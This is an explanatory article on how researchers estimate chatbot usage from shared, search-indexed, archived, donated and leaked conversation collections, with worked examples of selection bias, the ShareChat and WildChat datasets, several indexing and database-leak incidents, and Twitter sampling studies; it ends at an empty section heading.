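# Inferring how people use AI from shared, indexed and leaked chatbot conversations

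## What shared, indexed and leaked chat collections are and what is claimed from them

A chat collection is a set of real conversations between people and AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that researchers or journalists study to find out what people use AI for. The conversations come from web links that users published, search engines and web archives that copied those links, databases exposed by security failures, and volunteers. Social scientists call such material digital trace data, meaning records that people leave by using a service and that nobody produced for research.

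Outsiders study these records because AI companies keep the rest of their users' conversations private. OpenAI says in *From asking to doing* (2026) that ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, but it publishes only statistics about their messages. According to the documentation for those statistics, OpenAI takes 100,000 messages a month from personal accounts, has a language model label each one by topic and purpose, adds a small amount of random noise so that no single message can be traced, and releases the percentages. Nobody outside the company can read the messages, sort them into different categories or check whether a label was right. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford computer scientist Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, speaking of company reports in general.

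Anthropic, which makes Claude, acknowledges in *Enabling independent research* (2026) that the analyses AI laboratories publish often answer the laboratories' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In spring 2026 it let three outside groups study their own questions using roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only categories and percentages, not the text of the conversations.

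### Where the conversations come from

Conversations with most chatbots are private unless the user shares them. A shared link is a web address that a user creates so that others can read one conversation; Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) describes how this works for Claude. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat*, the largest collection to draw on such links across several services. They searched the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, for addresses that matched the pattern of each chatbot's shared links, then used a scripted browser to open every page and save the text. This produced 142,808 conversations from five services between April 2023 and October 2025, including 102,740 from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude. A conversation could appear in the collection only if the user had created a link and the archive had saved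 a copy of the page.

An indexed conversation is a shared conversation that a search engine has listed and can return as a result. Google's results included ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and Claude conversations in July 2026. Nolan (2026) describes the Claude incident in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*. Web archives hold many more. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 conversations on the Internet Archive, and pointed out that some users may have meant the link only for a friend.

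Leaked databases expose conversations that users never chose to share. Chat & Ask AI is a phone app that passes its users' messages on to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A misconfigured storage system left its records open. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher known as Harry found 300 million messages there from more than 25 million users, with each user's complete history and the time of every chat. Harry analysed a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages. Embarrassment and pride therefore could not affect which conversations became visible, but the users were all customers of one app.

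Other collections were gathered with users' consent. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free ChatGPT access through a website to anyone who agreed to have their chats recorded. The first release held 1 million conversations, and later releases hold several million. WildChat has become the standard public substitute for company logs. For example, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studies conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot that are not public, so it repeats its analyses on WildChat, where others can check them.

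In data donation, users request their own chat history from the company and give it to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on 300 people who used their right under European privacy law to obtain their ChatGPT records. They could also hand over the list of conversations they had shared with others, which would let a researcher compare what a person shared with what the same person kept private. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses a larger donation of 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom the researchers recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. These histories contain everything the donors had kept, including private matters, but the donors are people who take small paid jobs online and were willing to upload their chats.

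The remaining source is the companies' own samples, which come directly from full logs that outside collections can't draw on. Anthropic used to draw seven days of conversations for each usage report, and its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes a change to sampling some conversations every day. Company samples can still leave out some kinds of use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers personal accounts but not business accounts or the coding tool Codex, and OpenAI warns that the figures therefore probably understate business and technical use.

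### Population, sample, bias and sampling error

The target population of a claim about use is all the conversations, messages or people that the claim is about. "A tenth of ChatGPT messages last month concerned health" is a claim about every message ChatGPT received last month. Analysts often leave the target population unstated, though the answer can depend heavily on it. The AI Observatory, a project that Reuel co-leads, pooled 24,521 conversations from seven consent-based datasets. According to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the project found that the filter Anthropic uses to pick out work-related conversations would remove 48 percent of that pool, including a disproportionate share of the personal and sensitive conversations. Correct percentages for work use can therefore differ greatly from those for all use.

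A sample is the part of the target population that the analyst examines. In a random sample, chance alone decides which members are included, and the analyst knows the probabilities. Such a sample will still differ a little from the population by luck, which is called sampling error. Selection is the process that decides which members of the population enter a collection. When it favours some members over others, it causes bias, an error that pushes in the same direction every time. A collection of shared links is a nonprobability sample, meaning that members of the population had unknown, possibly zero, chances of being included. For example, a conversation that its user would never show anyone had no chance of being included.

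A made-up case shows how the two errors behave differently as a collection grows. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a year, and 10 million of them, or 10 percent, concern health. Users share one in every 100 other conversations but only one in every 200 health conversations, because health is private. The public links then number 950,000, of which 50,000, or 5.3 percent, concern health. Health conversations are half as likely as the rest to enter the collection, so their relative sharing rate is one half.

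Suppose one analyst draws random samples from the company's logs and another gathers shared links. The table shows the share of conversations about health that each would typically find, with one standard error in percentage points.

| Conversations examined | Random sample of all conversations | Shared links |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0% ± 3.0 | 5.3% ± 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0% ± 0.3 | 5.3% ± 0.2 |
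| 950,000 | 10.0% ± 0.03 | 5.3%, no scatter left |

For a true share *p* and a random sample of *n* conversations, the scatter is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so a hundred times as many conversations make it ten times smaller. A larger sample does not close the gap between 5.3% and 10%, because that gap comes from unequal sharing. If *r* is the relative sharing rate, the share the link collector finds approaches *rp*/(*rp* + 1 − *p*), here 0.05/0.95, which does not depend on *n*. Even collecting every public link would give a precise figure only for public links.

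Sampling error also affects company samples when they are divided into small groups. OpenAI cautions that its figures for individual American states vary more because they are based on small parts of the monthly 100,000 messages. A share of 8 percent has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points with 100,000 messages and about 1.6 points with 300.

A random sample of a chat collection keeps any bias in how the conversations were gathered and filtered. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI". The study starts from the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, drops those that met an immediate refusal and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and takes 100,000 of the rest at random. The sample represents the remaining conversations well, but they all came from visitors to one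 free website, and there is evidence that those visitors did not resemble chatbot users in general. Anthropic's outside partners tested their questions on WildChat before applying them to Claude conversations, and some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the Claude conversations. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's tilt towards casual and creative use. Because the comparison was with Claude, it does not show how far WildChat differs from ordinary ChatGPT use.

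### Six kinds of claim

Analysts draw several kinds of conclusion from chat collections, and some ask far more of the data than others. Here they are in rough order of difficulty, each with an invented sentence about the same subject:

- Existence: "Some people ask chatbots for help in disputes with their landlords."
- Minimum number: "At least 1,900 chatbot conversations in 2026 concerned a dispute with a landlord."
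- Contents of the collection: "Landlord disputes make up 2 percent of the 95,000 conversations in this collection."
- Share of all use: "Two percent of what people ask chatbots concerns landlord disputes."
- Trend: "The share of chatbot use that concerns landlord disputes doubled between 2024 and 2026."
- Comparison between services: "Landlord disputes make up a larger part of ChatGPT use than of Gemini use."

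A single genuine conversation is enough to show that a use exists. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) concludes from WildChat that readers, and not only professional authors, generate fiction with AI. Among its examples is a user who revised one time-travel romance in more than 30 similar conversations. The user came through an unusual website, but that doesn't weaken the claim that the use exists. The claim fails only if the record is fake, a program rather than a person produced it, or the analyst misread it.

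Minimum numbers are nearly as safe, because conversations missing from the collection can only push the true number up. They can still be wrong if the same thing is counted twice or mislabelled. Gupta and colleagues found some form of fiction in more than a third of over 500,000 English conversations, so if their labels hold, the minimum is over 160,000 conversations. The minimum number of people is lower, because they also found that a small group of heavy users dominates the fiction. Counting people is harder still in WildChat, where the only trace of a user is a scrambled IP address. One person may have several addresses and a household may share one, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* treats its user-level results from WildChat with caution.

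Describing what a collection contains involves choices, including how to average across services. Yan and colleagues report that seeking information is the most common purpose in ShareChat, at 39.6 percent of user requests when the five services are weighted equally. The share differs widely between services. It is 34.2 percent for ChatGPT and 63.3 percent for Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Weighting each service by its number of turns (a turn is one prompt and its answer) gives about 36 percent, because ChatGPT supplies more than four fifths of the turns. Both averages are valid. The labels also contain errors. The language model that sorted the messages agreed with human judgement on 82 percent of a test set of 100.

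Yan and colleagues conclude from their averages that information seeking "remains the core driver of LLM interactions" (LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots). Their data, ShareChat, are conversations that people chose to share and an archive happened to save. The conclusion follows only if people share their searches for information about as readily as their poems, code and quarrels, or if the differences are too small to change the ranking. That may be so, but ShareChat cannot be used to test this because it lacks the conversations people did not share. Similarly, fiction accounts for a third of the conversations in WildChat, but extending that figure to all ChatGPT use would require visitors to a free website to behave like the public at large, both paying and non-paying. Free access would draw someone who wants a hundred versions of one story.

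Trends are in one respect easier to estimate than shares, because if selection stays the same, the direction of change is correct even where the level is wrong. In the health example, a rise in the true share from 10 to 15 percent would appear among the shared links as a rise from 5.3 to 8.1 percent. But selection rarely stays the same. If the true share stayed at 10 percent and users merely lost their reluctance to share health conversations, the share among the links would nearly double, from 5.3 to 10 percent. OpenAI can say with some confidence that multimedia messages are its fastest-growing category, at 7.8 percent worldwide after it released a new image generator in April 2026, because it samples its own logs month after month. Trends in WildChat don't warrant that confidence. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations late in the collection period, and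 it uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of that traffic, which does not look like people chatting.

Chats shared from different chatbots may be selected in different ways. Yan and colleagues infer from the differences between services in ShareChat that users treat each chatbot as a specialised tool. The odds of information seeking (its proportion divided by the remainder) are 1.72 on Perplexity and 0.52 on ChatGPT. Selection multiplies the true odds by the relative sharing rate, which is how often information requests are shared compared with other requests. If people used the two services identically, this rate would have to be 3.3 times as high on Perplexity as on ChatGPT to create the gap. That is a large ratio, and Perplexity is a search product, so a real difference in use is more likely. A ratio of only 1.2 would explain the gap between Grok, the chatbot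 built into the social network X, at 42.8 percent and Gemini at 38.3 percent. People who share chats on X could easily differ by that much from people who share them elsewhere.

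## How a shared chat gets into a search engine, an archive and a dataset

A relative sharing rate combines every step of selection into one number. The user, the chatbot company, a search engine or archive, and finally the analyst control different steps. The table shows how ChatGPT conversations reached Google in the summer of 2025. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages and follow the links on them.

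| Step | Who controls it | Conversations it probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| A person uses the service | The person | Those of people who can reach the service and like it |
| The person has a conversation | The person | Those of heavy users |
| The user presses share | The user | Long, successful, funny or useful ones |
| The user makes it discoverable | The user, through the company's design | Those of people who want an audience or don't read the box they tick |
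| Someone posts the link where a crawler finds it | The user, a recipient or the company | Material that suits forums and social media |
| The crawler stores the page | The search engine or archive | Those linked from open, busy websites |
| The page survives until the analyst looks | The user, the company or the archive | Those that nobody regrets |
| The analyst's search finds it | The analyst | Those that match the addresses or words the analyst tried |

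For a claim about conversations, the first two steps only define the target population, since every conversation in it already has a user. The chance that a conversation enters the collection is the product of the other six:

*π* = *s* × *d* × *l* × *c* × *k* × *f*

Here *s* is the chance that the user shares the conversation, *d* the chance that a shared conversation becomes discoverable, *l* the chance that its link then appears where a crawler finds it, *c* the chance that the crawler stores the page, *k* the chance that the page survives, and *f* the chance that the analyst's search finds it. Each chance applies only to conversations that got through the earlier steps, which matters because the steps are related. Someone who posts a conversation on a forum is probably less likely to delete it than someone who sent it to a spouse, so the average deletion rate for all links would be the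 wrong figure to use in the product.

A topic's relative sharing rate is the product of its rates of getting through each step, divided by the same product for everything else, so small differences compound. If health conversations get through each of the six steps four fifths as often as other conversations, they are 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 times as likely to enter the collection. A topic with a true share of 10 percent would then make up 2.8 percent of the collection. Differences at two steps can also cancel out, in which case the collection looks the same as if they had never existed.

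The first two steps matter when the claim is about people. If one conversation in 1,000 reaches the collection, a person who has ten conversations a year has a 1 percent chance of appearing in it at least once, and a person who has 200 has an 18 percent chance.

There is some evidence that people tend to share their longer conversations, and weaker evidence that they share their less toxic ones. Yan and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation tool over ShareChat, their collection of conversations from shared links, and it flagged 2.9 percent of users' messages as toxic, against 6.05 percent in WildChat, where people agreed to have all their chats recorded. They take this as a sign that people share what they consider appropriate or valuable. But the rate was 3.08 percent in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million conversations from a website for trying out chatbots, and nobody chose those conversations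 for sharing. Much of the gap may therefore be due to WildChat's visitors. ShareChat conversations are also longer, averaging 4.62 turns against 2.02 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and about 1.6 in WildChat. People may share conversations they have put work into, but the other two averages may also be low because visitors to a free website ask one question and leave.

Shared conversations can contain private material. Before ChatGPT had shared links, some people used a browser extension called ShareGPT, which put their conversations on a website. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024, *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*) studied 50,496 conversations shared this way between December 2022 and March 2023. Software detected possible personal information in about 30,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the users may not have expected the site to display their conversations publicly. Fast Company's *Google could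 be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?* points out that a person may press share just to save the link for later.

### How product design changed who was exposed

In 2023, Google's search engine indexed shared conversations from Google's own chatbot, then named Bard. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google had introduced shared conversations about a week earlier and forgotten to block search engines from them. Websites do this partly through a file called robots.txt, which lists the addresses that crawlers should not visit, and Bard's file did not mention shared conversations. The number listed in Google's search engine doubled between one afternoon and the next morning.

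In June 2025, users of Meta's chatbot put text conversations, audio clips and images on a public feed built into the app, seemingly by accident, according to Axios. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, shows that in August the app offered "Post to feed" beside "Share a link", each with a plain explanation. The iPhone app displayed the feed on its home page. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, adds that Google also indexed the feed. A single tap on "Post to feed" shared a chat, made it discoverable and posted it, so the feed could include chats from people who would never have put a link on a website themselves.

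ChatGPT users had to choose separately to let a shared chat appear in web searches. The window for creating a shared link had an unticked box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" and, in smaller type, "Allows it to be shown in web searches". Below it were buttons for copying the link and for LinkedIn, Reddit and X. At the end of July 2025, Fast Company searched Google for part of the address used by shared links and found nearly 4,500 conversations, which it said was probably not the full count. OpenAI removed the box within days. In a statement printed by Search Engine Land, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it a "short-lived experiment" that gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

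A researcher had meanwhile scraped a much larger set, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. If Google already listed all of these when Fast Company searched, Fast Company found fewer than one in twenty of them. But the index may have grown in between, as it did for Bard. The analyst's own search, the last step in the chain, can miss most of a collection.

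The scraped conversations were still a tiny part of ChatGPT use. Yan and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 700 million people a week by mid-2025, which makes fewer than one indexed conversation for every 7,000 weekly users, so it matters a great deal who ticked the box. Some people wanted an audience. Willison argues that others may have ticked it without understanding it, because "discoverable" is jargon, the smaller type makes sense only to someone who knows how search engines work, and many users click through any question that gets in their way. When 404 Media tested the scraped set, it found many requests for LinkedIn posts, alongside confidential contracts and people trying to understand their relationships. This mixture is what one would expect if both groups were present, but it proves little about their sizes, since LinkedIn posts may just be a common request.

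Grok's share button came with no checkbox or warning. Nolan reports that Grok's website automatically published the link to every shared conversation and left it open to search engines, so using the button to email a conversation to yourself exposed it just as posting it on X did. Forbes, which broke the story in August 2025, contacted two of the users and found that neither knew their conversations were public. It counted more than 370,000 conversations on Google. The BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* reports that a search shortly afterwards showed nearly 300,000. Google's result counts are rough estimates, and these two searches differed by about 70,000.

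A shared Grok conversation was therefore almost certain to become discoverable and reach a crawler. Indexed conversations should be more representative of all shared conversations for Grok than for ChatGPT. Public listing also brings in conversations that would not otherwise exist. According to Nolan, some marketing professionals discussed scripting Grok conversations that mention their products, hoping to climb Google's rankings.

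Claude's shared conversations turned up in Google in July 2026, after members of a Reddit forum about Claude passed round a search phrase that listed them. Claude had no tick box either, but Anthropic did not publish the links. It told Axios that search engines can find a shared conversation only after someone has posted the link somewhere they can reach, such as a discussion forum. If so, the indexed Claude conversations were mostly ones that somebody had made public on purpose. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* recalls that Forbes had spoken the previous year to a Claude user whose work conversation was indexed and who denied having posted it online. Both accounts can be true if the person who received the link posted it.

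Google listed shared Claude conversations that Anthropic meant to hide. A site can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to open a page, or it can let them open the page and include a "noindex" instruction not to list it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found both on Claude's shared conversations on 27 July, though it could not establish whether both had been there before the weekend. When a site uses both, a crawler that obeys robots.txt never opens the page and so never sees the noindex instruction. Google can still list the page's address if another page links to it, but it won't have the text of the conversation. An analyst who searches for a word such as "diabetes" will therefore miss conversations about diabetes, and has to list all the addresses first and then open each one.

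Reports of how many Claude conversations appeared in search results vary even more than those for Grok. TechSpot describes at least 200 across more than two dozen pages of results, while The Decoder says Reddit users found thousands. The Decoder also reports that the conversations stayed on Bing and Brave after they disappeared from Google, so analysts searching on the same day could have found a full collection or nothing, depending on the search engine.

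### Deletion and the archive

The mix of conversations left in a collection depends on who removes the others. OpenAI had its shared conversations removed from Google in bulk, regardless of topic. Bulk removal doesn't change the mix of topics, but it leaves nothing to study for an analyst who arrives a week late. Users withdraw shared links individually, and those with embarrassing conversations have the most reason to do so once news coverage alerts them. A collection gathered after the headlines is therefore likely to hold fewer confessions than one gathered the week before, even if people confided in chatbots exactly as before.

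Archived copies can outlast both kinds of removal. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), written as OpenAI was clearing nearly 50,000 conversations from Google, reports that 110,000 ChatGPT conversations were still available in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. The Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, said that OpenAI had not asked for them to be excluded and that the archive would probably agree if it did. Analysts could therefore lose access to these copies at any time if OpenAI made that request.

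### How Yan and colleagues built ShareChat

Yan and colleagues noticed that people often post chatbot links on X, Reddit and Discord, but monitoring all of those sites was impractical, so they searched the Internet Archive by address pattern. The pattern was the service's web domain followed by "share" for ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Claude, and by "search" for Perplexity. The Perplexity pattern matches the address of the search itself, so Perplexity users may not have deliberately shared their conversations as ChatGPT users did.

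The URL pattern used in a search also limits which shared links an analyst can find. ChatGPT moved to its present domain in 2024, and earlier shared links used an OpenAI subdomain. Yan and colleagues list a ChatGPT pattern that covers only the newer domain. Their ChatGPT conversations still go back to May 2023, but the search could have missed links that the archive had saved only in the old form.

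The scripted browser that collected the text also clicked to expand hidden content, such as Claude's reasoning. Conversations whose users had withdrawn the link were lost at this point if the browser opened the live page, but not if it opened the archive's copy. Yan and colleagues used software to remove names, telephone numbers and other identifying details, and had a language model check the result.

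The records differ by service. ChatGPT and Grok pages include a time for each turn, and Perplexity pages include counts of views and shares. Claude pages yielded no creation dates, so the period covered by the 946 Claude conversations is unknown. The Grok conversations begin in December 2024 and the Perplexity ones in April 2023. Yan and colleagues warn that comparisons between services are therefore partly comparisons between periods. They could count users only for Perplexity, whose 17,305 conversations came from 4,763 people, an average of 3.6 each. For the other four services, they can't tell whether a few people supplied a large part of the collection.

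### What the route explains and what use explains

ShareChat holds more than a hundred ChatGPT conversations for every one from Claude. Yan and colleagues say this imbalance partly reflects how people really share and partly results from their sampling, and that they cannot separate the two. Comparing their totals with the numbers reported for Google shows how much the collection route alone can change the counts.

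| Service | Listed by Google | In ShareChat, from the Internet Archive |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | nearly 100,000 (August 2025) | 102,740 |
| Grok | nearly 300,000 to more than 370,000 (August 2025) | 14,415 |
| Claude | at least 200 (July 2026) | 946 |

Google had three or four Grok conversations for every one from ChatGPT, while ShareChat has seven ChatGPT conversations for every one from Grok. Both counts start from links that the same users created in largely the same period, so the reversal must come from later steps, not from differences in how much people use or share the two chatbots. xAI, which makes Grok, had opened its links to search engines, while ChatGPT users had to tick a box to open theirs. The Internet Archive found links by other means.

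The Google figures are rough, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. For Google's proportions to match ShareChat's, Google would have had to list more than two million ChatGPT conversations, over twenty times as many as the researcher scraped. Searches of the archive agree fairly well with each other, with Digital Digging finding 110,000 ChatGPT conversations there and Yan and colleagues finding 102,740. Neither Google nor the archive gives a usable estimate of how popular Grok is compared with ChatGPT.

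There may be few Claude conversations because Claude had fewer users than ChatGPT and because those users shared less. Anthropic also told Forbes in 2025 that it blocked crawlers from its shared conversations, unlike OpenAI and xAI, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. A crawler that respected the block would have saved none of them. The low count distorts the mix of topics within a service only if the conversations that got past the block differ from the others, which is hard to check with 946 conversations from an unknown period.

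English makes up 61.8 percent of ShareChat and Japanese 18.0 percent, and no other language reaches 3 percent. Japanese speakers may use chatbots a lot, share conversations often, or post links on websites that the archive's crawlers visit often. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of all conversations on these services are in Japanese. The odds of a conversation being in Japanese are then 0.05/0.95 = 0.053, against 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 in ShareChat, so Japanese conversations would have to be 4.2 times as likely to enter the collection as the rest. A few busy Japanese websites that publish chatbot links could produce that difference, and so could a habit of posting conversations on open sites rather than in private groups. Whatever the cause, it affects both comparisons between languages in ShareChat and results that pool them.

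The most direct way to look for such effects is to trace where each link appeared, count the conversations from each website, and see whether the result changes when the largest source is left out. The archive's index makes this hard because it gives the address and time of each saved page but not the page that led the crawler there. It is easier to collect the same service's conversations by two routes and compare them. If health makes up 4 percent of the ChatGPT conversations on Google and 9 percent of those in the archive, at least one route distorts the share of health conversations. If the two figures agree, the analyst has less reason to worry about crawlers but has learned nothing about the effect of the share button, because every conversation in both sets passed through it.

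The overlap between two routes can also give a rough estimate of how many public links exist. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. With 100,000 conversations from one route, 110,000 from another and an invented overlap of 20,000, the estimate would be 100,000 × 110,000 / 20,000 = 550,000 public links. The method assumes that being in one set does not make a conversation more likely to be in the other. But a link on a popular forum is likely to reach both Google and the archive, so the overlap will tend to be too large and the estimate too low.

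### Tests of Twitter's data streams

Social scientists had the same problem earlier with Twitter (now X), where they could check their samples against complete data. Twitter gave researchers a free stream of public tweets that matched chosen keywords, places or accounts. The stream was capped at 1 percent of all tweets at that moment. When the matches exceeded the cap, Twitter returned only some of them and did not disclose how it chose. The Firehose, a very expensive alternative, delivered every public tweet.

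*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared Twitter's free stream with the Firehose by running the same search on both between 14 December 2011 and 10 January 2012, using keywords and places connected with Syria. The free stream returned 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344. On an average day the stream delivered 43.5 percent of the matching tweets, and that percentage fell when the number of tweets rose.

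To find out whether this mattered, they ranked the most popular hashtags, the labels that users attach to tweets, in both sets. They also drew 100 random samples from the Firehose for each of five days, each as large as that day's free stream. The random samples identified the top ten hashtags well, but the stream did so inconsistently and sometimes ranked them in closer to the reverse of their true order. On long lists of hashtags, the stream did about as well as the random samples. Software that sorts texts into topics gave significantly better results with the random samples on four of the five days.

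This test is persuasive because it compares the stream with random samples of the same size, which rules out ordinary sampling error. The stream covered more than two fifths of the matching tweets, a far larger share of its population than any collection of shared links covers, yet the top of its hashtag list was still unreliable. A researcher with only the free stream would have seen a plausible list and no sign of the problem. The topic rankings that analysts draw from shared links are likewise least reliable at the top, where readers look first.

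Twitter's API, a channel through which one program requests data from another, also offered what was supposed to be a random 1 percent of all tweets, not filtered by keyword. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* (Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter, 2018) showed that anyone who understood the selection rule could influence the sample. Twitter selected tweets only by the millisecond at which they reached its servers. The 1 percent sample contained those that arrived within a fixed ten-millisecond window of each second.

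People typing by hand tweet at effectively random milliseconds, so the rule works for them, but it can fail for programs that tweet on a timer. Pfeffer and colleagues had one program send a tweet exactly every 42 seconds for several hours, and most of its tweets arrived within a narrow band of milliseconds outside the window. A program with slightly different timing could have hit the window repeatedly. As a result, the sample contained a large number of tweets from about 1 percent of such accounts and far too few from the others. People could also exploit the rule on purpose. In a post for SpringerOpen, the researchers describe using 100 accounts to distort what the sample showed for the hashtag #trump during the American presidential campaign of November 2016. A hundred sampled tweets on a topic would normally imply about 10,000 in total, but 125 well-timed tweets could be enough to put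 100 in the sample.

Other tests were more reassuring. *Variation across Scales* (2020) found that treating every tweet as equally likely to survive was a reasonable approximation for simple counts, such as tweets per user or per hashtag, even though the rate at which Twitter dropped tweets changed by the hour, minute, second and millisecond. Twitter also sent notices of how many tweets it had withheld, and these counts closely matched the number missing, so researchers could estimate the full totals from the sample alone. Nothing comparable exists for chatbot links, since neither Google nor the Internet Archive reports how many shared conversations it has failed to find.

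Analysts of shared links can copy one part of the Twitter work fairly easily. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) describes collecting old tweets a second time and using Twitter's error messages to work out how many had disappeared because users had deleted or protected them. Someone with a list of chatbot links could reopen all of them every month and record which have gone. Because the analyst already has the text of the missing conversations, they can break down the losses by topic and directly measure the survival step, at least for the months after the list was made.

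## What leaked databases can show that shared links cannot

If a chatbot company leaves its storage open, an outsider may obtain nearly every conversation on the service, including the shameful ones and the dull ones that nobody would bother to share. Most of the steps that turn a chat into a public link then drop out. For a claim about chatbot use in general, other chances replace them:

*π* = *a* × *h* × *e*

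Here *a* is the chance that the conversation took place on the exposed service, *h* the chance that the service still stored it, and *e* the chance that the failure exposed the tables and dates that contained it.

Suppose again that 10 percent of all chatbot conversations concern health, but 16 percent do on one app that advertises itself as a place to ask about symptoms. A complete copy of the app's database gives the correct figure for the app, 16 percent, with no sampling error. As an estimate for all chatbots, that figure is six points too high, because health conversations are 1.7 times as likely as others to take place on that app: (0.16/0.84)/(0.10/0.90) = 1.7.

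A database organised by user also lets an analyst answer questions about people, which ShareChat allows only for Perplexity. With complete histories, the analyst can count how many people ever asked about health and how many came back, and can check whether one person produced a hundred of the conversations.

### Chat & Ask AI

The Chat & Ask AI exposure, which became public in early 2026, is the largest of this kind. 404 Media reports that each user's file recorded the chats, their times, the name the user had given the chatbot, the settings and the model that answered. Because customers choose the model, an analyst could compare how the same group of people used several models. In ShareChat, by contrast, each chatbot has its own audience. The comparison would still be imperfect, because someone may pick one model for code and another for conversation.

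The published counts disagree, even though some probably come from the same people. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) credits Harry, the researcher who found the messages, with Firehound, a directory of leaking apps. heise online's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* attributes Firehound to CovertLabs, a security group whose figures appear in TechRadar's *Welcome to the ‘AI slop’ security crisis* and the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026).

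| Account | Exposed | Users | Average per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Media | 300 million messages | more than 25 million | 12 |
| TechRadar | 380 million messages | 18 million | 21 |
| OECD | 406 million records | more than 18 million | 23 |

Records may include things other than messages, and the counts may date from different days. Malwarebytes says the exposure also revealed data from users of other apps by the same developer, Codeway, so some of the 25 million may never have opened Chat & Ask AI. The law firm Gen Temizer's *Two-Minute Recap* (2026), which summarises breach notices to Türkiye's data protection authority, gives a far smaller figure for the app, 3,700 users. Codeway may have counted only residents of Türkiye, as another company on the list did, or its notice may concern a different incident.

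These differences affect any claim about how people use the app. An average of 12 messages, including answers, would mean that a typical customer tried the app briefly, while 23 suggests somewhat more attachment. Harry's sample of a million messages from 60,000 users gives a third average, about 17. If those were the users' complete histories, the sample had about 40 percent more messages per person than the database as a whole, so it may have leaned towards heavy users, who have had more chances to ask about any given subject at least once.

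404 Media reported mainly on what users asked the app to do, such as write suicide notes and explain how to make methamphetamine. A leak is better evidence that such uses exist than shared links are, since few people would publish these requests. The records can't show whether a person was serious or was testing what the chatbot would answer. Even an exact rate for such requests would apply only to people who installed this app even though the companies behind its models offer their own chatbots.

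### Which services, tables and dates become visible

Small developers probably leak more often than large ones, which would make leaked databases a poor cross-section of chatbots. Codeway's fault was a common mistake in setting up Firebase, a Google service that stores data for apps. According to Malwarebytes, Harry scanned 200 iPhone apps for the mistake and found it in 103. The OECD page gives a figure of 196 of 198 apps, but TechRadar describes the 198 as apps that CovertLabs had already identified as leaking, and heise online found the criteria for choosing them unclear. Harry's figure is therefore closer to a failure rate, though it depends on how he chose the 200 apps.

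Some leaked databases cover people who would not appear in any collection of shared links. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) describes how anyone with a Gmail account could read the conversations that Bondu's talking toy had recorded with children. The logs could show what children say to a toy, which ChatGPT links reveal almost nothing about, but they cover only families who bought the toy.

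Two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, pose the opposite problem because their users wrote so much. Fox News reports that more than 43 million messages were exposed, and heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone* reports about 400,000 users, or roughly 108 messages each. One of the researchers who found the leak said that virtually none of the material was safe for work. That fairly describes apps that sell virtual girlfriends, but it is weak evidence about chatbots in general. If an analyst pooled these messages with the 300 million from Chat & Ask AI, the companion apps would supply 1.6 percent of the users but 12.5 percent of the messages, and the pooled share of romantic messages would depend mostly on which companies had leaked data that year.

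Storage settings can limit which dates an analyst sees. Vyro AI, which makes the image generator ImagineArt and the chatbot Chatly, left a server open that held only two to seven days of logs at a time, according to Daily Security Review's *Popular AI Chatbots Leak Sensitive User Data from Unsecured Server*. Search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server since mid-February 2025, and researchers discovered it on 22 April. Two people who copied it a month apart would have had no messages in common. Neither copy alone could show a trend, and a copy made during an exam week could overstate how much people use a chatbot for homework.

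A leak may also contain several kinds of files. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million files from the AI service 302.ai in open storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that more than 144,000 of them were chat logs, under 1 percent of the total. The logs mixed private chats with customer support conversations about sex dolls. An analyst who pooled the two would count a shop's customer service as private use of AI.

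### Testing a conclusion about role-play servers

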